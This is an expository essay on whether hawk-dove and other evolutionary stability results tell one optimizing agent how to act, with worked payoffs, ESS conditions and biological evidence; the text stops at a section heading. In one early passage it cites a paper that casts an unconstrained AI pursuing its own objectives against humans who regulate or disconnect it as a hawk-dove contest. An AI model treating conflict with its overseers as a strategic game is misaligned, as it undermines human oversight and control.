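# Do evolutionary stability results apply to a single deliberately optimizing agent?

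## What an evolutionarily stable strategy is, and why its use for one agent is in question

An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a strategy that, once nearly everyone in a population plays it, does better than any rare alternative. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) brought the idea into wide use in biology, where it helped explain why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death. The ESS is now a central concept of evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviours become more or less common in a population according to how well they do against one another. Economists, anthropologists and philosophers have since applied the theory to behaviour that spreads by imitation or learning instead of by reproduction.

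In their mathematical survey *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) contrast evolutionary game theory with the older classical theory, while admitting that the contrast simplifies. Classical game theory concerns a rational individual who chooses among options to get the most out of dealings with others who are trying to do the same. Evolutionary game theory concerns populations whose members each have a fixed strategy. Strategies with higher payoffs spread by inheritance, copying, learning or even infection, without anyone having to decide anything.

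Evolutionary and classical game theory share their payoff tables, much of their vocabulary and many of their solutions, so it is easy to apply a result from one to a question that belongs to the other. The best-known evolutionary result, from a game called hawk-dove, has the form "play Hawk with probability V/C", where V is the value of a prize and C is the cost of an injury. A reader might conclude that an AI system in a dispute with those stakes would, or should, fight with that probability.

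Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, apply the hawk-dove game and the war of attrition to humans and AI. Hawk stands for both an AI that pursues its objectives without constraint and humans who respond with regulation or disconnection. They conclude that "mixed-strategy equilibria" will probably emerge between the two sides. They don't assign a V/C frequency to any AI, but a reader who knows the formula could easily do so. They prefer evolutionary game theory partly because it doesn't require players to be rational and maximize utility. This is a clear advantage for studying fish, but a much less clear one for studying an optimizing agent, meaning an agent that chooses its strategy by comparing expected results for a goal of its own.

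### The hawk-dove game

Two contestants meet over a prize worth V. A Hawk escalates and keeps fighting until it wins or is injured. A Dove is ready to share, but retreats as soon as the other side escalates. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win V or lose C through injury, so each expects (V − C)/2. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves get V/2 each. The interesting case is when C is greater than V, because if C were less than V, Hawk would be the better strategy whatever the other side did.

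Take V = 4 and C = 10. The payoffs to the player choosing the row are then:

| | Other plays Hawk | Other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

A pure strategy is one of the two actions. A mixed strategy is a rule by which one player chooses between the actions at random with stated probabilities. A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what it expects the other player to do. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

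Suppose a player expects the other to play Hawk with probability q. The expected payoff is −3q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 7q from playing Hawk and 2(1 − q) = 2 − 2q from playing Dove. Hawk's payoff is therefore higher by 2 − 5q, which is zero at q = 0.4. Hawk is the only best reply when q is below 0.4, and Dove is the only best reply when q is above it. At q = 0.4, both actions and any mixture of them have the same expected payoff.

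Three Nash equilibria follow for two players:

- The first player plays Hawk and the second plays Dove, for payoffs of 4 and 0. The Hawk would drop to 2 by turning Dove, and the Dove would drop to −3 by fighting.
- The first plays Dove and the second plays Hawk, with the payoffs reversed.
- Both play Hawk with probability 0.4, and each earns 1.2.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a different count, stating that hawk-dove has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies and exactly one in mixed strategies. Taken literally, that is a mistake, as the first two cases above show. The game does lack a pure equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, and the mistake is easy to make within evolutionary theory. If both players come from a single population and nothing marks one of them as "the first", then, as Hofbauer and Sigmund explain, only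 pairs in which both use the same strategy are of interest. They therefore call a single strategy an equilibrium when it is a best reply to itself. But for two particular players who can tell which of them is which, the two outcomes in which they play different strategies are also equilibria, and a prediction that mentions only the mixed one omits them.

### The two conditions for stability

Write E(X, Y) for the expected payoff of strategy X against strategy Y. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if both of these hold for every other strategy T:

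1. E(S, S) ≥ E(T, S).
2. If E(S, S) = E(T, S), then E(S, T) > E(T, T).

The conditions are usually read as describing a population of S-players with a few mutants playing T. Nearly every contest, for residents and mutants alike, is against an S-player, so the first condition is that mutants must not do better than residents in those contests. This makes S a best reply to itself, so every ESS is also a Nash equilibrium. The second condition applies when mutants do exactly as well as residents against S-players. Such mutants could become more common by chance until, as Maynard Smith and Price point out, meetings between two mutants are no longer rare. The residents are therefore safe only if they do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

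Neither pure strategy is evolutionarily stable. In a population of Doves, a single Hawk earns 4 while everyone else earns 2. In a population of Hawks, a single Dove earns 0 while everyone else earns −3.

Against the mix that plays Hawk with probability 0.4, Hawk earns 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and Dove earns 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Every possible mutant therefore earns the same against the mix as the residents do, so the first condition holds but rules out no mutant, and stability depends on the second. Against an all-Hawk mutant, the mix earns 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 0 = −1.2, while the mutants earn −3 against each other. Against an all-Dove mutant, the mix earns 2.8, while the mutants earn 2 against each other. For a mutant that plays Hawk with any probability q, the advantage of the mix is 5(q − 0.4)², which is positive unless q is 0.4. The mix is therefore an ESS, and the only one in this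 game.

When both sides play it, 16% of contests end in a fight (0.4 × 0.4), 48% end with one side yielding, and 36% end in sharing. The average payoff is 1.2 per player, compared with 2 if everyone shared. Injuries account for the whole shortfall, since a cost of 10 in 16% of contests averages 1.6 per contest, or 0.8 per player.

The general formula for this table is V/C, here 4/10, but it doesn't hold for every table of payoffs. *A Simple Game*, a College of the Holy Cross teaching page on hawk-dove, sets the prize at 50 and the loss from injury at 100, and when two Doves meet it subtracts 10 from each for the time and energy spent displaying. V/C would give 50% Hawks. Setting the two strategies' payoffs equal with the loss from displaying included gives about 58%, because displaying makes being a Dove slightly less rewarding. Anyone using the model to predict a frequency therefore has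 to justify every payoff in the table.

### Why a population settles at 0.4

The two conditions describe a resting point without any account of how a population would get there. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied one. They assumed that each individual uses one pure strategy for life, that its offspring use the same one, and that the payoff measures how fast its kind multiplies. From this they derived what later writers named the replicator dynamics. If x_i is the share of type i in the population, f_i is the payoff to that type and f̄ is the population average, then

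dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄).

A type's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less, in proportion to the gap. With only Hawks and Doves, and x for the share of Hawks, the standard numbers give

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 5x).

The last factor is the Hawk payoff minus the Dove payoff, both given above. At 20% Hawks, a Hawk earns 2.6 and a Dove 1.6, because a Hawk mostly meets Doves and takes the resource from them, so the share of Hawks rises. At 60% Hawks, a Hawk earns −0.2 and a Dove 0.8, because a Hawk now mostly meets other Hawks, so the share falls. The share rises whenever it is below 40% and falls whenever it is above, so a population that starts with some of each ends at 40% Hawks.

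Taylor and Jonker proved that, apart from some degenerate cases, every ESS is a stable resting point of this equation. The converse is also true with two pure strategies, but it can fail with three or more. They give an example of a population that returns to a mixture that is not an ESS. The theorem also depends on continuous change, since a population with separate generations can overshoot an ESS and spiral away from it.

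The population adjusts because Hawks that do badly leave fewer descendants, not because any individual Hawk becomes less aggressive. The 40% can be either the share of lifelong Hawks or the probability with which every individual picks Hawk, and Taylor and Jonker remark that their mathematics does not distinguish the two.

### The war of attrition

In many contests, two animals display at each other without risk of injury, and the one that persists longer gets the prize. Maynard Smith (1974) worked this case out in full in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*. Each animal decides in advance how long it will persist. Both lose one unit of payoff per unit of time until one leaves, and the other then gets the prize, worth V.

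No fixed waiting time can be stable. If everyone waits for the same time m, a mutant that waits a moment longer wins every contest and loses almost nothing by the extra wait. An m large enough to deter anyone from waiting longer is also unstable, because once m is above V/2, the average contestant loses by taking part and a mutant that leaves at once does better.

What is stable is a particular spread of waiting times. For the spread to be an equilibrium, every waiting time must earn the same against it. Consider a player that has waited for some while and could hold on for one more instant. The instant costs its own length, and it brings in V if the opponent happens to quit during it. These balance only if the opponent's chance of quitting, per unit of time, is 1/V, and they must balance at every moment, however much time has gone by. A constant rate of quitting yields the exponential distribution,

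p(x) = (1/V) e^(−x/V),

whose mean is V. Maynard Smith then checked the tie-breaking condition against mutants that always wait for exactly m. The exponential strategy's advantage over them is 2Ve^(−m/V) − 3V/2 + m, which is positive for every m.

When V = 4, a contestant's planned wait averages 4 units, but it varies widely and exceeds 4 about 37% of the time. The contest ends when either side quits. Each quits at a rate of 1/4, so the contest ends at a rate of 1/2 and lasts 2 units on average. Each side therefore loses an average of 2 by waiting. Together they lose 4, the full value of the prize, so the expected net gain from taking part is zero.

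That looks absurd if the prize is a meal and the contestants burn energy to win it, since the population would starve. Maynard Smith answers that V must measure the winner's advantage over the loser, not the full value of the food, because the loser can look for another meal. He adds that a group would do best with very short contests. The stable outcome is the one that individual selection can maintain, and it may be bad for everybody.

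### Selection and choice in the original papers

Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 paper tried to explain why male snakes wrestle without using their fangs and why male deer lock antlers but don't attack an exposed flank. Biologists usually explained such restraint as good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price looked instead for an advantage to the individual, simulating 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. In a population of Hawks, which fought all-out, a Hawk averaged −19.5, while a "Mouse", which fled from any dangerous attack, averaged 19.5. A "Retaliator", which fought by the conventions until its opponent escalated and then usually escalated in return, was stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits this paper with the two-strategy game and its V/C rule, but that game is a later simplification. The paper does give the exponential solution to the war of attrition, though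 without deriving it. Maynard Smith's 1982 book, *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, became the standard treatment.

Maynard Smith wrote in 1974 that in human conflicts people choose strategies by reason to satisfy their desires, or at least that game theorists analyse them that way. In animal contests, natural selection favours strategies according to the reproductive success they bring. He thought this made the theory easier to apply to animals, because injury, food and lost time can all be measured by their effect on reproductive success, whereas there is no agreed scale for comparing money with death.

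He also thought that reasoning players in the war of attrition would agree to toss a coin, with the loser leaving at once, rather than draw waiting times from an exponential distribution. With V = 4, each side would gain 2 on average, compared with nothing under the ESS. The agreement can hold even without an enforcer, because leaving immediately is the loser's best reply if it believes the winner would otherwise persist beyond 4 units. Animals can sometimes avoid a long contest in a similar way by following a convention, such as the later arrival giving way, so Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, tied their expectation of a mixed ESS to symmetric contests. But a convention has to arise by chance before selection can favour it, whereas reasoning players can propose one.

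On that division an agent that foresees, compares and chooses belongs with the coin-tossers, unless something about its situation puts it back among the animals. Several things might. Before an evolutionary stability result bears on one such agent, somebody has to settle:

- whether the result describes the make-up of a population or the randomizing of one player;
- whether the agent has any reason to play the stable mix, given that every other strategy earns the same against it;
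- who adjusts to whom, since the pull towards 0.4 comes from a single pool of players and two separate learners can upset it;
- what the payoffs count, which might be offspring, standing relative to rivals, or progress towards the agent's own goal;
- whether the agent can look ahead and bind itself to a course of action before the other side chooses;
- whether the opponent is a copy of the agent, or enough like it that their choices go together;
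- whether the agent can predict its opponent, read its plans or steer what it does.

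## Deciding whether a result describes a population or one player's randomizing

"Hawk with probability 0.4" can describe two different populations. In a population of fixed types, 40% of individuals fight in every contest and the other 60% never fight. In a population of randomizers, every individual fights in a random 40% of its contests. The total number of fights is the same in both, but the two populations support different claims about any one member, and readers of such a result usually want a claim about one agent.

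According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists connect a mixed ESS with the replicator dynamics, in which no individual mixes, by reinterpreting the strategy's probabilities as population frequencies. They then speak of an evolutionarily stable state, which is a set of frequencies of fixed types that satisfies the ESS conditions when one reads the frequencies as probabilities.

The abbreviation ESS doesn't show which of these an author means. Taylor and Jonker use "Evolutionarily Stable Strategies" in their title, but in their formal definition ESS stands for "evolutionarily stable state".

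### Why the arithmetic is the same

A contestant's expected payoff depends on its opponents only through the chance that the next one plays Hawk. As the University of Florida's *The Hawk-Dove Game*, a course page, points out, that chance is the share of Hawks if the population consists of fixed types, and the common probability of fighting if everyone randomizes. Call it h. With V = 4 and C = 10, a player that fights with probability q expects

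2 − 2h + q(2 − 5h)

in both cases. At h = 0.4 the bracket is zero, so every q earns the familiar 1.2, and 16% of contests end in a fight under either reading.

These two populations are the extremes. Half the individuals could fight 20% of the time and the other half 60%, or a tenth could be lifelong Hawks while everyone else fights one time in three. Any arrangement that averages 40% is in balance, which is why *The Evolution of Strategy Variation* (Orzack and Hines, 2005) calls the prediction of some ESS models ambiguous. The hawk-dove model predicts the population's overall mix, which could come from a single randomizing type or a collection of different types.

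The ambiguity gets worse when behaviour can depend on role. Hammerstein and colleagues (2006) consider hawk-dove between the owner of a resource and an intruder, with the rule "flip a coin in either role". Two different mixtures of types produce that behaviour. One has equal shares of lifelong Hawks and lifelong Doves. The other has equal shares of lifelong Hawks, lifelong Doves, players that fight only as owners, and players that fight only as intruders. An observer cannot tell these mixtures apart by counting how often owners and intruders escalate.

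The war of attrition has the same two readings. When V = 4, about 63% of waiting times in the stable distribution are below 4 units. This could mean either that about 63% of individuals have a lifelong limit below 4, or that every individual draws a new limit for each contest and about 63% of those draws are below 4.

An observer has to follow individuals to tell fixed types from randomizers. A fixed-type animal that fought yesterday will fight today, while a randomizer has a 40% chance of fighting today whatever it did yesterday. In a population of fixed types, 16% of pairs that meet repeatedly fight every time and 36% share every time, whereas every pair of randomizers sometimes fights and sometimes shares.

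All of this assumes a very large population and random pairing. With assortment, for example, lifelong Hawks would meet other Hawks more than 40% of the time.

### A stable population that is not an ESS

With only two strategies, the choice of reading makes no difference to whether the mix is stable. With three it can. Taylor and Jonker's example of a stable mixture that is not an ESS has these payoffs to the row player:

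| | Against type 1 | Against type 2 | Against type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type 1** | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| **Type 2** | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Type 3** | 1 | 4 | 3 |

When the three types are in the ratio 15 : 11 : 9, each earns 86/35, or about 2.46, so their shares don't change. If a small group enters with types 1 and 2 in the ratio 18 : 17 and no type 3, the newcomers also average about 2.46 against the residents. The second ESS condition then requires the residents to do better against the newcomers than the newcomers do against each other. The residents average 2.242 and the newcomers 2.264, so the residents fail this condition.

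A population of fixed types nevertheless returns to 15 : 11 : 9. The newcomers' small advantage is an average over two types, and against the newcomers type 2 earns 3.06 while type 1 earns only 1.51. Type 2 therefore multiplies faster, and the newcomers lose the 18 : 17 ratio that produced their advantage. Taylor and Jonker describe the population as moving sideways, towards more of type 2, and then spiralling back to where it started. The newcomers could keep their advantage only by keeping their ratio, which would require type 2 individuals to transfer some of their reproductive success to type 1 individuals.

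If each newcomer randomizes, playing action 1 with probability 18/35 and action 2 with probability 17/35, and its offspring inherit those probabilities, the ratio stays at 18 : 17 however well either action does. If the residents also randomize, playing the three actions in the ratio 15 : 11 : 9, the newcomers do better than the residents once there are enough newcomers to meet one another, and their advantage grows as they spread. The newcomers wouldn't last either, because a mutant that always plays action 2 earns 3.06 against them, while they earn 2.26 against each other. This table has no ESS, although a population of fixed types can settle into a stable state.

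How much the two readings differ depends on one entry in the table, the payoff to type 2 against itself, which is 1 above. Taylor and Jonker show that the balanced mix is an ESS only if this entry is below 0, but that a population of fixed types returns to the mix after a disturbance as long as the entry is below 3. For values just above 3, a disturbed population keeps circling the balanced mix indefinitely.

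This can't happen in hawk-dove, because with only two strategies, a disturbed population can only have too many Hawks or too few. The 0.4 mixture is stable whether individuals play fixed strategies or randomize. But anyone who takes a mixture from a game with more strategies, such as one that adds Retaliators, has to check which kind of stability the author proved.

### Which kind of variety selection favours

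In a very large, randomly paired hawk-dove population at 40% Hawk, selection is neutral between fixed types and randomizers. In *Pure versus mixed strategists*, Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998) worked through increasingly complex models, from simple fluctuating selection to hawk-dove in a finite population, to find what makes selection favor one over the other. They concluded that natural selection does distinguish a mix of fixed types from individuals that randomize, in subtle ways, and that the usual ESS framework is limited because some versions of it treat the two as equivalent.

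Fluctuating selection can favor randomizing even when there are no contests. Suppose each year is wet or dry with equal chance, and the same for every plant in a field. A seed that germinates at the right time for the year leaves 3 descendants, and one that germinates at the wrong time leaves half a descendant on average. A lineage that always germinates early, or always late, multiplies by 3 in one kind of year and by 0.5 in the other, so by 1.5 over one wet and one dry year. A large lineage whose seeds randomize evenly between early and late multiplies by 1.75 every year, or about 3.06 over two years, so it soon outnumbers both fixed types.

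Randomizing does not raise an individual seed's expected number of descendants, which is 1.75 whether it germinates early, late or at random between the two. The lineage benefits because growth compounds over the years and a randomizing lineage never has a year in which all its seeds germinate at the wrong time. If each seed experienced independent weather, the fixed types would also average 1.75 every year, and randomizing would have no advantage. Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom (2008), in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty*, therefore judge the best amount of variety by a lineage's long-term growth rate. An agent that cares only about its own expected result in one decision does not have this reason to randomize.

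A changing environment doesn't always favour randomizers, though. In the model from *Comparing environmental and genetic variance as adaptive response to fluctuating selection* (2011), an advantage to being rare can keep several genotypes in the population, while the benefit of spreading risk can favour a genotype whose offspring vary.

Hawk-dove in a small population is at the other end of the range, where being unable to meet oneself helps Hawks and hurts Doves. Take 40 lifelong Hawks, 60 lifelong Doves and one individual that fights with probability 0.4. The randomizer can meet all 40 Hawks and all 60 Doves, and its expected payoff is 1.2. A Hawk can meet only 39 other Hawks, along with the Doves and the randomizer, and its expected payoff is 1.242. A Dove can meet all 40 Hawks but only 59 other Doves, along with the randomizer, and its expected payoff is 1.192. The fixed types average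 1.212, slightly more than the randomizer.

But in a small population, chance births and deaths keep moving the number of Hawks away from 40, and the randomizer then does better than the average of the others. With 30 Hawks and 70 Doves, its expected payoff is 1.6, against an average of 1.557 for the others. With 50 of each, it is 0.8, against 0.767. This happens because members of whichever type is in surplus do badly, and the randomizer acts like them less often than the average individual does.

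The two effects cancel when the number of Hawks differs from 40 by about 5 in a typical generation, which is how much it would vary if each of the hundred individuals independently had a 40% chance of being a Hawk. Fixed types have the advantage if selection makes the number vary less than that, and the randomizer has the advantage if chance makes it vary more. Orzack and Hines likewise found that finite population size can both favor and hinder the evolution of a single randomizing type. Their simulations produced such a type less often than earlier work had reported. The formula V/C is therefore no reason to assume that the individuals in a real population randomize.

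### What biologists have found in nature

The best-known animal that may randomize is a digger wasp, *Sphex ichneumoneus*. Females lay their eggs in underground burrows. They usually dig their own, but two females sometimes occupy the same one. The two fight whenever they meet, and only one lays an egg there. Brockmann, Grafen and Dawkins (1979), in *Evolutionarily stable nesting strategy in a digger wasp*, tested two explanations against field data from two North American populations.

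In the first explanation, some wasps start burrows and others join them, and the founders do better when a joiner arrives. The data decisively contradicted this. In the second, some wasps dig while others enter burrows that a digger has abandoned, perhaps because the burrow became temporarily unsuitable. An entering wasp doesn't distinguish an empty burrow from an occupied one, so sharing is an accident. This model's numerical predictions fitted one population very well but failed in the other. Even so, the paper counts the wasps as one of the few known examples of a mixed ESS in nature.

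A population of lifelong diggers and lifelong enterers could fit the predicted frequencies as well as a population of wasps that each randomize, so a good fit would not by itself show that the wasps randomize. Using records of individually marked wasps, Brockmann and Dawkins (1979), in *Joint Nesting in a Digger Wasp as an Evolutionarily Stable Preadaptation*, found that individuals did not specialize in digging or entering, and that the same wasp did both. In their 1979 paper with Grafen, they tried replacing the word "strategy", which they thought confusing, with "decision", meaning a moment at which the animal commits future time to a course of action.

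A stable pattern of nesting also does not make the wasps good forward-looking optimizers. Dawkins and Brockmann (1980) report that the same wasps seemed to commit the "Concorde fallacy" in their contests over burrows, deciding whether to carry on based on past investment.

In a review of alternative ways of reproducing within one sex, Gross (1996) was much more sceptical and wrote that the mixed strategy "has not been realized in nature". A common alternative is the conditional strategy, in which each individual follows a rule such as "fight if you are large, otherwise yield". In *Evolution of alternative mating tactics*, Plaistow, Johnstone and colleagues (2004) note that biologists have interpreted most differences in mating tactics as conditional, though a few look like stable mixtures of inherited types. The ruff, a wading bird, is a familiar example of inherited types. A male's genes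 determine whether he defends a display site, attends another male's site or passes for a female.

Conditional strategies can produce 40% Hawks without fixed types or randomizing. A mixed ESS requires fighting and yielding to have equal payoffs, but a conditional strategy does not. Small animals may do worse than large ones and still yield, because fighting would leave them even worse off. An observed frequency near V/C is therefore weak evidence for the model unless somebody has also compared the payoffs.

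Experimenters have examined both arrangements in yeast. When glucose and galactose are both present, some genetically identical cells switch on the genes for using galactose and others don't. *Phenotypic heterogeneity implements a game theoretic mixed strategy* reports experiments with mutants that played "pure" strategies, keeping these genes either always on or always off. Each mutant, when rare, could invade a population of the other, as in the hawk-dove game. The mutants therefore behave as fixed types whose stable mix depends on their relative success, while the ordinary strain produces both kinds of cell from a single genotype. The stable mix of mutants did not necessarily maximize the growth of the whole population.

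### How to tell which reading a paper supports

The word "strategy" in a title settles very little, and a probability in the conclusion settles no more. The assumptions are a better place to look:

- **What passes from one individual to the next.** If offspring or imitators copy an action, the model is about fixed types. If they copy a probability of acting, it is about randomizers. Taylor and Jonker's differential equation is of the first kind.
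- **Which mutants the author allows.** A proof that considers only all-Hawk and all-Dove mutants says nothing directly about randomizing ones. The full ESS test covers every mixed strategy.
- **How many strategies there are.** With three or more, a simulation that settles down has not shown that the final mix is an ESS.
- **How large the population is, and who meets whom.** A small population or non-random pairing can favour one kind of variety over the other.
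- **What the data record.** Counts of fights or tactics across a population fit both readings. Evidence that individuals randomize has to come from repeated observations of the same individuals, and it also has to rule out a conditional rule.

The basic hawk-dove model, with two strategies and a very large, randomly paired population, predicts the overall frequency of fighting but doesn't determine whether each individual randomizes. If the overall frequency is 40%, concluding that each individual fights 40% of the time requires further evidence about how individuals choose whether to fight.

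### What each reading says about one individual

If the population consists of fixed types, 0.4 is the probability that a member picked at random is a Hawk. It reflects the observer's uncertainty about which member was picked, since no member chooses between fighting and yielding. The probability does not apply to an agent that somebody built separately or that came from another population, because that agent is not a random draw from this one.

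If the population consists of randomizers, 0.4 describes each member and is a fair forecast of what any of them will do in its next contest. That forecast depends on the member having the disposition that spread through the population, so it doesn't apply to an outsider that has the same payoffs but picks its strategy in some other way.

The difference can double an optimizing agent's average payoff against such a population. When it meets a stranger from either kind, the agent should expect a Hawk with probability 0.4, and it earns 1.2 on average whatever it does. Now suppose it has watched its opponent in one earlier contest. If the opponents are fixed types, it knows which type it faces, so it can yield to the Hawks for 0 and fight the Doves for 4, which averages 2.4. If they are randomizers, the earlier contest doesn't help it predict the next one, and it still earns 1.2.

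## Asking whether a rational agent has any reason to play the stable mix

Against a stranger from a population at 40% Hawk, an optimizing agent could play the stable mix, but it would do just as well by always fighting or never fighting. Zollman (2020) writes in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that, more generally, a player who knows that the others are playing their parts of a mixed Nash equilibrium has "no affirmative reason" to play its own. This isn't a problem for biologists, because selection can hold a population at 40% Hawk without any animal having a reason to maintain that proportion. But anyone who advises an agent to play Hawk with probability 0.4 needs to give a reason for doing so.

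### The agent's own decision

Against an opponent that plays Hawk with probability q, fighting earns 2 − 5q more than yielding, so the agent has a single best action unless q is exactly 0.4. Mixing the two actions earns a weighted average of their payoffs, so it can't beat the better one.

| Opponent's chance of playing Hawk | Always Hawk | Always Dove | Hawk with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
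| 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Uncertainty about q gives the agent no reason to play the mix, because only its average estimate of q matters. If q is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5, the agent should act as if it were 0.35, and fight. The mix is a best reply to only one value of q, and at that value every other strategy does equally well.

It is also strange advice because it ignores the agent's own stakes. Suppose the prize becomes worth 8 to the agent but stays worth 4 to the opponent. In the mixed equilibrium, each player's probability of fighting must leave the *other* player indifferent. The opponent therefore now fights 80% of the time, while the agent still fights 40% of the time, even though the prize is worth twice as much to it as before.

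A single agent can sometimes gain by randomizing. Zollman describes a driver, from a 1997 paper by Piccione and Rubinstein, who must turn at the second of two identical barns to get home but can't remember whether she has already passed one. Getting home is worth 3, driving past both barns is worth 1, and turning too early is worth 0. Always turning gets her 0, and never turning gets her 1. If she turns with probability 1/4 at each barn, she expects 9/8, because she has some chance of going straight once and then turning. Randomizing helps her because she has to follow the same rule at two points that she can't tell apart. This reason to randomize doesn't apply to a single hawk-dove contest, which has only one decision point.

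### Why resistance to mutants doesn't break the tie

The second ESS condition doesn't supply the missing reason, even though it applies exactly when strategies tie against the mix, because it compares how residents and mutants do when they meet mutants.

Suppose a share ε of a population are mutants who always play Hawk, and everyone else plays the 0.4 mix. A random opponent now fights with probability 0.4 + 0.6ε, and the residents earn 1.8ε more than the mutants. If 1% of the population are mutants, that advantage is 0.018. It exists only because the mutants have made fighting more common, which hurts them more than the residents. Unless its opponent is a copy of it or can anticipate its choice, a single agent doesn't make that opponent more likely to fight by deciding to fight, so it doesn't incur this penalty for leaving the mix.

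Rock-paper-scissors shows that the ESS condition has little to do with one player's decision. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie t. Against an opponent that plays each action a third of the time, every strategy earns t/3, whatever t is. But this even mix is an ESS only if t is negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case t = 0, where a Rock mutant does as well against its own kind as the mix does against it, so the game has no ESS. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, give a version with positive t, where mutants that all play the same action do better against each other than the residents do against them. Changing t from slightly negative to slightly positive makes the population unstable, but a player facing an evenly mixing opponent is still indifferent among all strategies.

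### Being unpredictable

The usual reason given for randomizing is that it stops an opponent from exploiting a pattern. This reason works well in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each put down a coin, and Ann wins if the coins match. If Ann always plays heads and Bob works this out, she loses every time. If she flips her coin, her expected payoff is zero whatever Bob does, and no other strategy guarantees her as much.

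Zollman reports that the poker player Annie Duke used this reasoning against Erik Seidel, who knew her game well and adapted faster than she could. She switched to a strategy that limited her maximum loss, and beat him.

Even in poker, the benefit comes from the opponent's uncertainty, and the player doesn't have to be uncertain herself. Zollman cites a 1949 analysis by Bellman and Blackwell in which the player follows a fixed rule, bluffing on some losing cards and not on others. The opponent can't see the cards, so he can't tell a bluff from a good hand. Randomizing is useful when the player has no other way to hide what she will do, and only if the opponent can't predict the outcome of the randomization.

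Hawk-dove is not zero-sum, and the safety argument favours Dove rather than the stable mix. Every strategy does worst against an opponent that fights. Against that opponent, always fighting earns −3, the 0.4 mix earns −1.2 and always yielding earns 0, so Dove has the best worst case. Being predicted hurts a player in matching pennies but not a Hawk, because an opponent that foresees a Hawk does best to yield.

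A less extreme kind of caution doesn't lead to the mix either. Suppose the agent knows only that q is between 0.2 and 0.6, and wants the highest expected payoff it can be sure of within that range. Zollman shows that this rule can favour flipping a coin when each of two options does badly at a different end of the range. But in hawk-dove, every strategy does worse the more the opponent fights, so the cautious agent should plan for 0.6 and yield.

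One cautious rule, minimax regret, does lead the agent to fight with probability 0.4. The rule minimizes the most the agent could fall short of the best reply. If the agent fights with probability p, it falls short by 3p against a Hawk and by 2(1 − p) against a Dove. The larger shortfall is smallest at p = 0.4, where both are 1.2. But the agreement with the equilibrium depends on the two players having the same stakes. If the prize is worth 8 to the agent and 4 to its opponent, an agent following minimax regret fights 80% of the time, while its equilibrium probability is still 40%.

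The rule also ignores anything the agent knows about its opponent, so an agent that is 90% sure of facing a Dove would still yield more often than not. Zollman's objection to any theory on which an agent strictly prefers a mixture to the actions in it applies to this rule too. Once the coin has come up Hawk, the agent's largest possible regret rises from 1.2 to 3, so it would rather flip again than play Hawk.

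Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that mixed equilibrium captures why people randomize, even when they do. A tax authority, for example, audits at random to influence taxpayers, would like them to know how it does so, and cares which audit rate it uses, whereas a player in a mixed equilibrium doesn't care which probability it uses. In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) argues that a good deal of confusion arises because the conventional interpretation of "strategy" doesn't fit the way game theorists use the word, and mixed strategies are one of his examples. He also regards game theory as a study of the concepts people use in thinking about conflict, not an attempt to predict behaviour, so on his view V/C isn't a prediction of what a player would do.

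### Small private differences

In 1973, John Harsanyi proposed what is now called purification as a way around the indifference problem. If each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons the other can't see, each can have a definite best action without the other knowing which action it is.

In the standard example, give each player a private bonus b for fighting, perhaps because of a passing mood. Each bonus is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, and the two bonuses are independent. A player who expects the other to fight with probability q should fight if

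2 − 5q + b > 0, or b > 5q − 2.

The chance that a player's bonus is that high is (0.1 − (5q − 2))/0.2. In a symmetric equilibrium this chance must equal q, which gives q = 2.1/5.2, or about 0.404. Players with a bonus above roughly 0.019 fight and the rest yield. No player randomizes, and only a player exactly at the cutoff is indifferent. If the bonuses range only from −0.01 to 0.01, q becomes 0.4004, and it approaches 0.4 as the range shrinks toward zero.

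This explains how 40% fighting could come from players who each have a reason for what they do, but it gives none of them a reason to randomize. A player with a bonus of 0.05 should fight, and would do slightly worse by playing the 0.4 mix. Zollman therefore thinks that purification justifies using mixed strategies in models but undermines them as advice.

Osborne and Rubinstein object to explaining mixed strategies by private information. One objection is that people usually have reasons for their choices, so it is hard to accept that deliberate behaviour depends on something irrelevant. Harsanyi's version partly escapes this objection, because the bonus matters a little to the player. They also object that few analysts who use mixed equilibria identify the hidden factors.

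Their remaining complaint, that the predicted behaviour is fragile, is harder to answer. If a manager's decisions depend on what he had for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs can make everyone's expectations wrong. In the example, suppose everyone's bonus rises by 0.1, so that bonuses range from 0 to 0.2, but players haven't noticed the change in others and keep the old cutoff of 0.019. About 90% of them now fight. Once they understand the change and raise the cutoff, the figure falls back to about 42%. A shift worth 2.5% of the prize can therefore make the 0.4 forecast badly wrong until expectations catch up.

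*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* combines private information with the older idea of concealment. Each player privately knows how likely it thinks the opponent is to find out its mixed strategy. For typical two-person games, the paper shows that equilibria with this private information can come close to the original mixed equilibrium while almost every type of player strictly prefers what it does. The preference comes from the risk of being found out, so an agent has no such preference if it is sure its opponent will learn nothing about its choice.

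### The mix as the other player's belief

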